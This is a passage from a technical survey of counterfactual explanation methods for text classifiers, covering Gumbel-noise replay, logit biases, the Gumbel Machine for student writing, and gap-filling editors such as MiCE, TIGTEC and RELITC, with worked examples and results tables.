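*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inverter by altering the language model that writes the text. A language model can sample a token by adding random noise to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. The method infers noise that would have produced the original text, then runs the altered model with the same noise. Suppose "good" has a logit of 3 and noise of 0.4, for a total of 3.4, and "bad" has a logit of 2 and noise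 of 0.9, for a total of 2.9. The original model picks "good". If the alteration lowers the logit of "good" to 2.4, its total falls to 2.8 and the altered model picks "bad". With no alteration, the method returns exactly the original text.

Even so, the texts changed more than they should have. One alteration edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome. Its counterfactuals of unrelated sentences, which began with words from Wikipedia, differed from the originals by a normalised edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. On sentences about the Louvre, only 55 percent of counterfactuals moved it to Rome, and some also changed its founder and founding date. This is partly because the model bases each word on the previous ones, so one changed word can lead to others. Even a perfect inverter would not be enough to keep a counterfactual close, because the alteration itself can have side effects.

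### Leaving the counterfactual as a vector

If the goal is to learn how a classifier responds to a concept such as gender, the altered vector may not need to become text at all. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, feed it straight to the classifier. They split a text's BERT vector into a part $x^{\parallel}$, which contains the information that a linear model could use to predict the concept, and a part $x^{\perp}$ with everything else. They keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace $x^{\parallel}$ with a typical value for texts that have the new concept value $z$:

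$$x_{Z \leftarrow z} = \begin{bmatrix} W(z)\, x^{\perp} + b(z) \\ x^{\perp} \end{bmatrix}$$

Fitting a linear regression to texts with value $z$ gives $W(z)$ and $b(z)$. Suppose each part is a single number, and in women's biographies the gender part averages $0.5x^{\perp} - 1$, where $x^{\perp}$ is the other part. A man's biography with $x^{\perp} = 2$ then gets a new gender part of 0, whatever it was before. For a concept with two values, the method changes only one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vector. This gives an exact guarantee of closeness, but only in the vector space.

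Lemberger and Saillenfest tested whether classifiers treat these vectors like real counterfactuals, using template sentences in which they could swap names and pronouns. A classifier that predicts a person's mood gave the vector and the rewritten sentence the same label 83 percent of the time when its training data had no link between gender and mood, and 72 percent of the time when the data did link them. The vectors are therefore a less accurate substitute for rewritten sentences when the classifier is biased, which is when explanations are most needed.

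The vectors separated the two classifiers more clearly, though, when measured by the average shift in predicted probabilities. Changing gender in the vector shifted the unbiased classifier's probabilities by 0.013 and the biased one's by 0.280, while rewriting the sentence shifted them by 0.159 and 0.225. Rewriting also introduces a new first name, which may affect the prediction for reasons unrelated to gender.

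On real restaurant reviews, the vectors gave the correct direction for each effect but sometimes the wrong size. When people edited reviews to make the service good instead of bad, the predicted rating rose by 1.36 stars on average, while the vectors gave a rise of 2.02. For food, the rise was 1.83 stars with human edits and 2.15 with the vectors.

Nobody can tell from a vector which words mattered or whether it describes a plausible text. For single words, Lemberger and Saillenfest could look up the nearest real word, which turned "bridesmaids" into "groomsmen", but there is no equivalent lookup table for whole texts. The method also needs training texts labelled for the concept, so it can measure the effect of gender or service on a prediction but can't detect an influence that nobody labelled.

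## How can generation be biased toward the original wording?

A language model that rewrites a text from left to right often changes words that have nothing to do with the new label. A decoding bias counters this by adding numbers to the model's token scores (logits) at each step to make the original wording more likely. Unlike GYC, which also acts during generation, it doesn't have to optimise the model's stored vectors for every text.

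### Raising the logits of the original's tokens

The simplest decoding bias adds a constant $\alpha$ to the logit of every token that occurs in the original:

$$\ell'_t(v) = \ell_t(v) + \alpha \cdot [v \in x]$$

Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, and the bracket is 1 if $v$ occurs anywhere in the original $x$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model is rewriting "the film was good" as a negative review and always picks the highest-scoring token. After "the", it gives "film" a logit of 1.9 and "movie" 2.1. After "the film was", it gives "good" 1.0 and "bad" 3.0. The logits in this section's examples are invented.

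| α | "film" against "movie" | "good" against "bad" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 against 2.1 | 1.0 against 3.0 | the movie was bad |
| 1 | 2.9 against 2.1 | 2.0 against 3.0 | the film was bad |
| 3 | 4.9 against 2.1 | 4.0 against 3.0 | the film was good |

Any α between 0.2 and 2.0 keeps "film" and still yields "bad". A larger α restores "good", and the output is then the original text, which is not a valid counterfactual. This range exists only because the logit gap between "bad" and "good" is larger than the gap between "movie" and "film". If "bad" had a logit of 1.1, no α would work, since keeping "film" requires an α above 0.2 and any α above 0.1 restores "good". The bias does not depend on which words carry the label.

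Many systems sample tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, and then no α is fully reliable. The best value here, 1.1, gives "film" and "bad" a probability of 0.71 each, so the model writes both only about half the time.

A large α also harms fluency, because it boosts the same tokens at every position. After "the film was", the tokens "the" and "film" also get the bonus, although neither fits. If their logits are −1.0 and −3.0, an α of 5 raises the probability that "the" comes next from under 2 percent to 11 percent. A long original contains most of the common English words, so the bias favours those words everywhere, regardless of their order in the original.

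The change in a token's probability also depends on the text before it, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes. For example, adding 1 to a single token's logit raises its probability from 50 to 73 percent in one position, but only from 1 to 2.7 percent in another.

A position-specific bias adds α only to the original's own token at each position, so "film" is boosted only in second position and "good" only in fourth. "The" therefore gets no boost after "was", and the bias preserves word order as well as vocabulary. But it still favors "good" as strongly as "film", and it works only while the new text lines up with the original position by position.

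### The Gumbel-max trick

A more refined position-specific bias comes from the randomness of sampling itself. As described earlier, a model can sample a token by adding noise to each logit and picking the highest total. This is called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, a program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into Gumbel noise:

$$g = -\log(-\log u)$$

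The noise is 0.37 when $u$ is 0.5 and 2.25 when $u$ is 0.9. With this noise distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. A token with a logit of 3 is chosen over one with a logit of 2 in 73 percent of draws.

The advantage over ordinary sampling is that a program can save the noise and reuse it. If the noise stays the same while the prompt or the model changes, every difference in the text comes from that change, not from new random draws.

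In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) reused the random noise from a model's original text to generate an altered version. They saved the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory, then changed one word and had the model regenerate the rest with the same noise. They tested two models of about eight billion parameters each on 2,000 questions from chat users, and the new endings had a lower edit distance to the originals than endings generated with fresh noise.

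Replay doesn't always keep a text close to the original. One model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. When Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve, replay reproduced the next sentence exactly but then diverged, and Maeve ended the story in the arms of her lost love. The new name had slightly shifted the model's probabilities, and the first different word led to others.

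### Inferring noise for a text that already exists

People wrote most of the texts that need a counterfactual explanation, so there is no stored noise to replay. The method of Ravfogel and colleagues, which came up earlier as a way to avoid embedding inversion, infers the noise by hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position this has three steps:

1. Draw a total (logit plus noise) for the original's token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v \exp(\ell_t(v))$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary.
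2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, allowing only values below the first total.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is the noise.

The inferred noise is drawn so that the original's token wins at every position in the unaltered model. Many sets of noise would have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives different noise and sometimes a different counterfactual. In the earlier example, a change to the model lowered the logit of "good" from 3 to 2.4, while "bad" stayed at 2. The altered model writes "bad" in 18 percent of draws with inferred noise, compared with 40 percent with fresh noise.

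Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test whether supposedly narrow changes to a model have broader effects. They gave the original models the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let them generate up to 25 more tokens. Two of the changes used MEMIT, a technique that edits a single fact in a model's weights: the Louvre edit described earlier, and one that changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Others steered the model's internal vectors toward honesty or toward biographies of women, and one replaced the model with a version trained to follow instructions.

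The two fact edits changed unrelated sentences least, though the changes seem unevenly spread. Of five randomly chosen examples for each fact edit, four were unchanged and one changed a great deal. After the koala edit, for instance, the location given for a moth species changed from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy. The other alterations changed every example.

The Louvre edit often failed to change the museum's location, even in sentences about the Louvre. The edit may have been weak, but replay could also be partly responsible. The inferred noise made the original model generate "Paris", so it usually favours "Paris" in the altered model as well. A replay method therefore has the same conflict between closeness and validity as a logit bias.

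### Why the counterfactual depends on the noise model

Nobody can check whether the inferred noise is right, because different sampling procedures can match on every token's probability and still produce different counterfactuals. For example, inverse transform sampling, a standard alternative, lists the tokens in a fixed order, lays their probabilities end to end as intervals from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose interval contains that number.

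Suppose the vocabulary is ordered "bad", "fine", "good", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The number 0.45 then gives "good". If a new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the same number gives "fine", even though "fine" is now half as likely as before. If "good" had come first in the list, the choice would have stayed "good". The counterfactual therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary.

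The Gumbel-max trick rules this out through a property called counterfactual stability, which means the choice can switch only to a token whose probability has grown relative to that of the original token. In the example, "good" fell to 83 percent of its former probability and "fine" fell to 50 percent, so the choice cannot switch from "good" to "fine". It can switch to "bad", whose probability doubled. Chatzi and colleagues found that inverse transform sampling produced texts farther from the original than Gumbel-max did, though still closer than texts generated with fresh noise.

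Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if a procedure adds independent noise from one distribution to every logit and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But other kinds of procedure can also be counterfactually stable, and they may give different counterfactuals. The case for Gumbel noise therefore rests on convenience and precedent as well as mathematics. When a human wrote the text, the noise reflects where the author's words departed from the language model's predictions, and it is even further from describing how the text was produced.

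### Replay with an adjustable strength

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, turned replay into a similarity control with a dial. Their system rewrites a student's text so that it would earn a different score on one criterion, such as organisation or wording, while staying close to what the student wrote. They call the decoding method β-hindsight control:

1. Give the language model a prompt with the scoring rubric and the student's text, and compute the logits at each position of that text.
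2. For the token the student used, draw Gumbel noise large enough to lift it above the highest logit. Its logit plus this noise becomes a ceiling.
3. For every other token, draw noise that keeps its total below the ceiling.
4. Put the new target score in the prompt and write the new text, choosing at each position

$$y'_t = \arg\max_v \left( \ell'_t(v) + \beta \, g_t(v) \right)$$

where $\ell'$ are the logits under the new prompt, $g$ is the stored noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. Once the new text is longer than the original, the method uses fresh noise at full strength.

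The next table applies this to "the film was good" when the prompt asks for a negative review. The last two columns give each token's total for two values of β.

| Position | Token | Old logit | Inferred noise | New logit | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | film | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.05 | **3.4** |
| 2 | movie | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | **2.13** | 2.4 |
| 4 | good | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
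| 4 | bad | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | **3.04** | **3.4** |

In this example, the result is "the movie was bad" when β is 0.1 and "the film was bad" when β is 1. Any β above about 0.17 keeps "film", but "good" returns only when β exceeds 5.

The noise acts like a bias toward the original word at each position, and the bias is stronger the more surprising that word was. If a student's word scored three points below the model's top-scoring word, its noise has to be at least 3, so the bias is strongest for the student's most distinctive choices. Where the student's word was also the model's top-scoring word, the noise can be small, so it does less to preserve the word when the prompt changes.

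McNichols and colleagues draw noise without summing over the vocabulary, but their noise doesn't follow the exact distribution that hindsight sampling gives. When the student's token already has the highest logit, their method always gives it positive noise. Under hindsight sampling, a token with a probability of 0.9 would get negative noise about a third of the time. This error hardly matters for keeping a text close to the original, since it favours the original wording.

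### Similarity and validity on student writing

McNichols and colleagues tested the system on two sets of texts. CLASSE contains summaries that students in grades 3 to 12 wrote of short passages. The summaries are about 68 words long, and experts scored them from 1 to 4 on five criteria. DREsS contains essays of about 310 words by university students learning English, scored from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The system produced 2,000 rewrites for CLASSE and 1,200 for DREsS, spread over all possible score changes, up or down.

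Similarity here is 1 minus the normalised character edit distance. Validity is harder to define than with a sentiment label, because if the target score is 4, a rewrite that scores 3 is a smaller miss than one that scores 1. McNichols and colleagues therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between the target and achieved scores and penalises each miss by the square of its size. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini scored the rewrites. Its agreement with human scorers on the summaries was 0.62, compared with 0.64 between two humans.

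Llama 3.1 8B generated the rewrites after two rounds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce student texts, given the rubric and each text's score. Preference training then used pairs of student texts for the same prompt to train it to favor the text with the requested score over one with a different score. The table gives results with and without each part.

| Training | β-hindsight control | CLASSE similarity | CLASSE validity | DREsS similarity | DREsS validity |
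|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| None | on | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Supervised only | off | 0.382 | 0.151 | 0.290 | 0.102 |
| Supervised only | on | 0.795 | −0.026 | 0.733 | −0.005 |
| Supervised and preference | off | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Supervised and preference | on | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Adding the control to the fully trained model raised similarity on the summaries from 0.324 to 0.391 and barely lowered validity, from 0.688 to 0.668. On the essays, it more than doubled similarity, from 0.224 to 0.477, but reduced validity by a third, from 0.608 to 0.404. The essays changed more despite having the lower β (0.05 against 0.1), so a given β doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of closeness and needs tuning for each kind of text.

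With supervised training alone, the control destroyed validity, probably because changing the target score in the prompt had little effect on what the model wrote. Even without the control, its validity was only 0.151 and 0.102. Replaying the noise then brought back most of the original summary, which keeps its old score. Since the target always differs from that score, returning every summary unchanged would give a validity of about −0.33 if the judge reproduced the original scores. Preference training fixed this by teaching the model what separates one score from another. This gives words that fit the target a lead in the logits that the noise can't easily override, like the two-point lead of "bad" over "good" in the running example.

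Supervised training also made the noise more effective. McNichols and colleagues explain that a model without this training assigns student prose a low probability, partly because of its mistakes, so the inferred noise mostly reflects that low probability. A model trained on student prose assigns it a higher probability and can follow the noise more closely.

Some of the gain in similarity may come from less random sampling rather than from the original's noise. Multiplying fresh Gumbel noise by 0.1 is equivalent to dividing the logits by 0.1 before the softmax. This low temperature makes the model choose the most probable token almost every time. Because the prompt contains the student's text and an instruction to stay close to it, less random sampling may copy more of that text whichever noise the method uses. Generating rewrites with fresh noise at the same β would separate the two effects.

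Another ablation gives better evidence that the noise matters. With β at 1, where the noise has full strength, the untrained model reached a similarity of 0.612 on the summaries, compared with 0.314 for the same kind of prompt without control. When McNichols and colleagues removed the student's text from the prompt, similarity fell to 0.331, so replay seems to need a model that already tends to copy.

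### Comparison with the plain logit bias

McNichols and colleagues also tested the bias from the start of this section, which adds α to the logit of every token in the student's text. Varying β gave a much wider range of trade-offs between similarity and validity than varying α, and validity fell less as similarity rose. Values of α or β outside the tested ranges changed the logits so much that the model's writing collapsed.

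The comparison is less thorough for α than for β. The experiments on summaries covered six values of β but only three of α (0.01, 5 and 10). An α of 5 multiplies a token's odds by almost 150, while 0.01 has almost no effect, so these experiments did not include the moderate values that work in the film example. The experiments on essays did include an α of 1. The result agrees with what the mechanism predicts, but it probably understates what a well-tuned logit bias can do.

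A stronger model with a good prompt is also competitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given examples of each score level, reached a similarity of 0.418 and a validity of 0.484 on the essays. Its rewrites were less similar to the originals than the Gumbel Machine's, but more of them hit or came near the target. On the summaries, the Gumbel Machine did better on both measures.

### What teachers noticed

Four people with experience of teaching English each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. In each pair, one rewrite came from the Gumbel Machine and the other from Llama, prompted to make minimal edits. The target was always the top score of 4, and the automated judge gave the two groups nearly the same average, 3.64 and 3.68. The prompted model had done badly when the targets included low scores, but this target suited it because a language model tends to write well by default.

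The teachers found the Gumbel Machine's version closer to the student's text in 64 of the 200 comparisons and the prompted version closer in 39, and saw no difference in the other 97. On a scale from 1 (no similarity) to 3 (clear similarity), the Gumbel Machine's versions averaged 1.77 and the prompted ones 1.67. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both averages are low. One published rewrite turned a student's two sentences about global warming into five and had a similarity score of 0.24.

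The teachers didn't find either method more useful overall. But in the 64 cases where they judged the Gumbel Machine's version closer, they preferred it for teaching 47 times and the other version 16 times, with one tie. McNichols and colleagues conclude that closeness matters for useful feedback.

That conclusion calls for caution because a teacher who liked one version may have rated it higher on everything. In the same 64 cases, the teachers also said that the Gumbel Machine's version improved the score more, by 44 to 17, although the two methods tied on this question overall. The teachers also had low agreement about similarity, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one of them answered "same" in 36 of 50 cases.

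### When the new text falls out of step

β-hindsight control ties noise to positions, so the noise for the fourth token of the original always acts on the fourth token of the new text. This is fine for one-for-one swaps. The effect of an insertion is a deduction from the algorithm here, since the experiments on the Gumbel Machine did not isolate it. Suppose the new text is to be "the long film was bad":

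| Position | Token that the noise favours | Token that the new text needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | film | long |
| 3 | was | film |
| 4 | good | was |
| 5 | none (fresh noise) | bad |

To insert "long" before "film", the logit for "long" must first outweigh the noise favouring "film". After that, the noise is one position ahead of the text, so it favours "was" where "film" belongs. With a low β, the logits easily outweigh the noise, and the only drawback is that the noise no longer protects the rest of the original. With a high β, the noise may put words in the wrong place. Inserting a word at the start of a 68-word summary leaves almost none of the noise aligned with the text, while adding a sentence at the end does no harm. The method should therefore favour additions at the end over insertions near the beginning, even when an early insertion would be the smaller edit.

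"The film was not good" has a related problem. The noise favours "good" at position 4, where "not" must go, and nothing favours "good" at position 5, where it must go.

One of McNichols and colleagues' published examples suggests that the prompt can make up for lost alignment. The rewrite of a student's 48-word summary about civil service jobs adds a clause to the first sentence and makes other changes, and it is already 57 words long before its last sentence. The method has run out of stored noise by then. Yet the last sentence repeats the student's almost word for word, with its mistakes corrected, so the model must have taken it from the copy of the summary in its prompt.

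Chatzi and colleagues' replay method avoids the problem when the edit is to an opening that the user supplies. Generation resumes with the noise for the next original token, however many words the edit added or removed. When they deleted "trusty" from the first sentence of the Captain Lyra story, the rest of the regenerated story was unchanged except for its last few words. The method doesn't help when the model inserts a word partway through generation.

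de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, describe the same limitation and test a remedy. Their aim was to make a model answer a question and its paraphrase in similar ways, by using the same noise for both answers. Noise tied to positions makes it likelier that both answers have the same token in the same place, but it doesn't help if the token comes a few words later in one of them. Their remedy carries the noise forward. After each step, the chosen token gets new noise, and every other token keeps its old noise, rescaled to remove the information that it has just lost. A word with high noise therefore stays favoured until the model uses it. De Mijolla and colleagues prove that each answer taken alone still follows the model's normal probabilities.

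They measured the similarity of answers to 300 pairs of questions with text embeddings, on a scale up to 100.

| Model | Independent noise | Noise tied to positions | Noise carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

Carrying the noise forward added 2 to 3 points for the two base models and about half a point or less for the chat models, whose answers were already similar. Misalignment therefore measurably reduces similarity, at least for base models. The experiment used paraphrased questions and no target label, so it doesn't show how much carrying the noise forward would help a counterfactual. To use this method on a human-written original, one would also need a way to infer noise that carries over from word to word.

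### Keeping words or keeping meanings

Even when the noise is perfectly aligned, replaying it preserves tokens rather than their meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. A model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to face the animal. Replay favours the token "2", so it makes a cautious player more likely to face the lion.

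Pona and colleagues propose to infer noise for a property of the text, such as caution or a person's profession, and then to favour new texts that have the same property. They tested this on 250 biographies generated by GPT-2 XL, after steering the model from male toward female subjects. The most probable profession changed in 40 percent of cases with the token-level replay of Ravfogel and colleagues, and in 4 percent with the method of Pona and colleagues. The test favours the latter method, which was set up to preserve the profession, but replaying the noise for every word still often failed to preserve one of the main facts in the text.

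The drawback is that the new biography may describe another professor in entirely different words. That is acceptable for studying how a model behaves, but a reader who wants to know which words changed a classifier's decision would have to compare two unrelated texts. A counterfactual explanation needs to stay close to the original wording, so for this purpose a property such as the profession is more useful as an additional check on the rewritten text than as a replacement for replay.

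## What is gained by editing only a few chosen positions?

A decoding bias makes the original's words more likely but guarantees none of them. A simpler way to preserve wording is to choose which positions may change and copy everything else. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens by their influence on the classifier.
2. Hide the most influential ones.
3. Have a language model fill the gaps, given the target label. This step is called infilling.
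4. Run the classifier on the result, and hide more tokens if the label hasn't changed.

In "the film was good", the ranking would ideally put "good" first. The language model then receives "the film was ___" with a request for negative text, and might fill the gap with "bad". The other three words don't change, so if the model fills the gap with only one word, at most a quarter of the text changes.

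### MiCE

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced a version of this approach that later methods often use as a baseline. MiCE first trains an editor based on T5, a language model that can fill a gap with any number of words. For each training text, it hides 20 to 55 percent of the tokens, choosing those with the largest classifier gradients. It then puts the text's label in front and trains T5 to restore the hidden words, so T5 learns which words go with which label. To produce a counterfactual, MiCE puts the target label in front instead.

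MiCE uses a binary search to choose how much of a text to hide. In a review of 230 tokens, it first hides 27.5 percent, or about 63 tokens, and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. If one of them flips the label, it tries half that share, 13.75 percent. If that is too little, it tries 20.6 percent, and it stops after four tests. If nothing has flipped the label, it starts another round from the three most promising texts, with at most three rounds in total.

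The smallest share this search can test is 3.4 percent, or eight of the 230 tokens. Edits can be smaller because T5 may put some of the original words back.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on a RoBERTa classifier for each of three tasks: film reviews, newsgroup topics and multiple-choice reading questions. Edit size is the word-level edit distance divided by the number of words in the original. Each cell gives the flip rate, then the average edit size.

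| Version | Film reviews | Newsgroups | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MiCE | 100%, 0.173 | 99.2%, 0.261 | 91.5%, 0.331 |
| Random words hidden in training | 100%, 0.257 | 96.8%, 0.378 | 79.9%, 0.440 |
| No training of the editor | 99.5%, 0.360 | 94.1%, 0.418 | not tested |

On film reviews, training MiCE's editor halved the edit size but barely changed how often the edits flipped the predicted label. Removing the label in front of the text from both training and editing made edits about twice as large, while the flip rate stayed above 99 percent. MiCE tries so many texts that one of them usually flips the prediction, and a better editor lets it succeed with fewer hidden words.

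All this sampling is slow. A film review took about 15 seconds in 2020, and each round after the first required 180 generated texts.

MiCE also doesn't guarantee that every change is necessary. Ross and colleagues suggest a stricter definition of a minimal edit, in which no part of the edit would flip the label by itself, but their search doesn't check for this. Restoring each changed word in turn and rerunning the classifier would be a partial check that takes little compute.

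### One word at a time

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, hide a single token, test replacements from a masked language model, and only then move on to another token. Each candidate gets a cost, where lower is better:

$$\text{cost}(x') = -p(y' \mid x') + \alpha \, \frac{1 - \cos(x, x')}{2}$$

The first term is the classifier's probability for the target label, and the cosine compares sentence embeddings. TIGTEC keeps failed candidates in a queue and continues from the one with the lowest cost.

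TIGTEC's distance term has little influence at the weight used, α = 0.3. A drop in cosine similarity from 0.97 to 0.81 adds only 0.024 to the objective it minimizes, so a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the target probability offsets it. TIGTEC's edits are probably small mainly because it changes one word at a time and checks the classifier after each change.

On 1,000 film reviews averaging 57 tokens, TIGTEC succeeded 98.2 percent of the time and changed 4.2 percent of the words. MiCE succeeded slightly more often (99.6 percent) but changed 18 percent. CLOSS, which caps the share of tokens it may change, succeeded on 97.3 percent and changed only 2.3 percent. TIGTEC's target was harder because the new label had to reach a probability of at least 65 percent. A black-box version of TIGTEC succeeded 92.7 percent of the time with edits of about the same size.

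### Which gap to fill first

When a method hides several words, the order of filling can affect the result. RELITC, from Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, fills the gap where its language model is most certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Suppose a model must fill the gaps in "the ___ was ___" to make the text negative. With invented probabilities, it gives "film" 0.4, "food" 0.3 and "hotel" 0.3 for the first gap (entropy 1.09), and "dull" 0.9 and "cold" 0.1 for the last (entropy 0.33). RELITC fills the last gap first because its entropy is lower, probably with "dull", then recomputes the probabilities for the first. "Film" should now be more likely, since people rarely call food dull. Filling from left to right would have chosen the noun before the adjective was known.

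RELITC otherwise resembles MiCE: it uses binary search to choose how much of the text to hide, and it puts a label in front of the text. It fills the gaps with BERT instead of T5, so each gap gets exactly one token. Betti and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets.

| Texts (average words) | RELITC flip rate | RELITC edit size | MiCE flip rate | MiCE edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
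| Yelp reviews (111) | 94.3% | 0.124 | 99.9% | 0.239 |
| Tweets, offensive or not (23) | 99.8% | 0.204 | 100% | 0.246 |
| Yelp sentences (8) | 97.0% | 0.150 | 100% | 0.190 |
| Tweets, sexist or not (15) | 78.4% | 0.290 | 98.3% | 0.540 |

RELITC's edits are smaller on average in every row, but the averages leave out its failures. Betti and colleagues also compared the methods text by text, counting a failure as a loss and ignoring ties. By this count, RELITC made the smaller edit for 72 percent of the Yelp reviews but only 53 to 56 percent of the texts in the other datasets. Its low flip rate on the last dataset comes mostly from failed attempts to turn harmless tweets into sexist ones. Only 15 percent of the tweets in that dataset are labelled sexist, so BERT had few examples to learn from.

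The order in which RELITC fills the gaps explains little of its advantage. On Yelp reviews, filling from left to right gave almost the same edit size (0.129) and flip rate (94.8 percent), though the texts were slightly less fluent. The length of the fillings probably matters more. RELITC and MiCE both hid about 17 percent of the tokens in those reviews, yet MiCE's edits were nearly twice as large. Limiting the share of hidden tokens therefore doesn't limit the edit size if the model can write a whole phrase in each gap.

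*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) hides important words in a review and prompts a large language model to replace only those. The model may still change other words, but a program could prevent this by copying only the replacements into the original review.

### When the ranking is wrong

Suppose the ranking for "the film was good" puts "film" first, "was" second and "good" third. A method that may hide only one word can then only fill in "the ___ was good", and "the ending was good" is still positive. If it may hide more, it reaches "good" only after hiding the other two, and might return "the plot dragged badly". A bad ranking therefore makes the method fail under a strict edit limit and change more words than necessary without one.

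Bhan and colleagues tested the choice of positions by ranking words at random instead of by the classifier's attention weights. TIGTEC's success rate fell only from 96.2 to 92 percent, but the share of words it changed rose from 4.2 to 9.4 percent. The random-word version of MiCE is weaker evidence, because Ross and colleagues describe it as a change to the editor's training, not to how the final search chooses positions.

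Even reasonable ways of ranking words can lead to edits of different sizes. Betti and colleagues normally used a gradient-based ranking, but on a sample of 100 Yelp reviews they also tried SHAP, a black-box method that estimates each word's contribution to the prediction. With SHAP, the share of text hidden fell from 17.2 to 9.3 percent, and edit size fell from 0.119 to 0.084.

Ranking words by gradient size doesn't distinguish words that support the current label from words that oppose it. In "the film was good but slow", both "good" and "slow" may have large gradients, but replacing "slow" is unlikely to make the review negative. Benoit Cea (2026) ran into this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* when extending MiCE to Spanish radiology reports, where the classifier marks each of three findings as present or absent. Benoit Cea tried a ranking that takes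 the gradient's sign into account and reverses the order. The flip rate rose from 85.6 to 99.7 percent in one setting and changed by between −0.7 and +2.1 points in the five others.

The thesis is inconsistent about which words the new ranking hides first. Under its formula, the words that support a finding come last, but its discussion of the results describes the method as hiding those words. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking can matter a great deal, but not why this one worked.

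The multilingual version, MMiCE, also flipped more than 99 percent of labels on Chilean hate-speech tweets and all of them on English film reviews. Its edit sizes on the film reviews, 0.133 and 0.146, are not directly comparable with MiCE's 0.173, because Benoit Cea used a different classifier and counted characters instead of words. Fluency was worse on the Spanish texts, where perplexity rose from 166 for the original radiology reports to between 310 and 364 for the edited ones.

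### Insertions, deletions and other edits

One-token gaps, like CLOSS's swaps, can't produce "the film was not good". T5 can produce it by filling the last gap with "not good", but only if the method hides a word next to the place where "not" belongs. With either kind of gap, the method can't move a word it hasn't hidden. Betti and colleagues suggest letting RELITC delete tokens or fill a gap with any number of them.

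Inserting text can reveal flaws in a classifier that replacing words one for one cannot. Ross and colleagues trained a reading-question classifier on data in which the phrase "It is interesting to note that" often preceded the correct answer. MiCE then inserted "interesting to note that" in 17.2 percent of its edits, which exposed the classifier's reliance on the phrase. A method that only highlights influential words could not have found this reliance in texts that lacked the phrase.

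Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, treat each kind of edit as a move in a search. Their method can replace a word, insert one between any two words, or delete one. It can also substitute a word that is typical of the target label and has the same part of speech, or, for sentiment, an antonym. A language model rejects texts that are much less natural than the original. The search picks its next text by the lowest value of

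$$(1 - w)\, d(x, x') + w\, h(x')$$

where $h$ measures how far the classifier's confidence in the target label still falls short. The first search has $w = 1$ and looks only for a flip. Each later search halves $w$, so distance counts for more, and the method keeps the closest valid text found so far. Users can choose any distance $d$ without retraining a model.

Gilo and Markovitch compared this method with MiCE on texts of up to 256 words. The search minimised word edits for the first pair of columns and embedding distance for the second pair.

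| Texts | Word edits, search | Word edits, MiCE | Embedding distance, search | Embedding distance, MiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.560 | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.084 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.448 | 0.320 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Airline tweets | 0.257 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.043 | 0.110 |

MiCE needed fewer word edits on the two sets of longer reviews, although the search was allowed almost twice as much computation. One likely reason is that when the search finds nothing better, it returns the nearest training text that already has the target label, which is usually a different review altogether. MiCE had the same fallback in this comparison but probably needed it less often. Because the fallback text always has the target label, the flip rate is always 100 percent, and failures appear as large distances instead.

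The words typical of the target label were the most useful addition. Without them, edit size rose on all eight datasets that Gilo and Markovitch tested, for example from 0.088 to 0.135 on film-review sentences. Removing antonyms made no significant difference, perhaps because the other moves already supplied words like "worst" for "best".

### When one edit isn't enough

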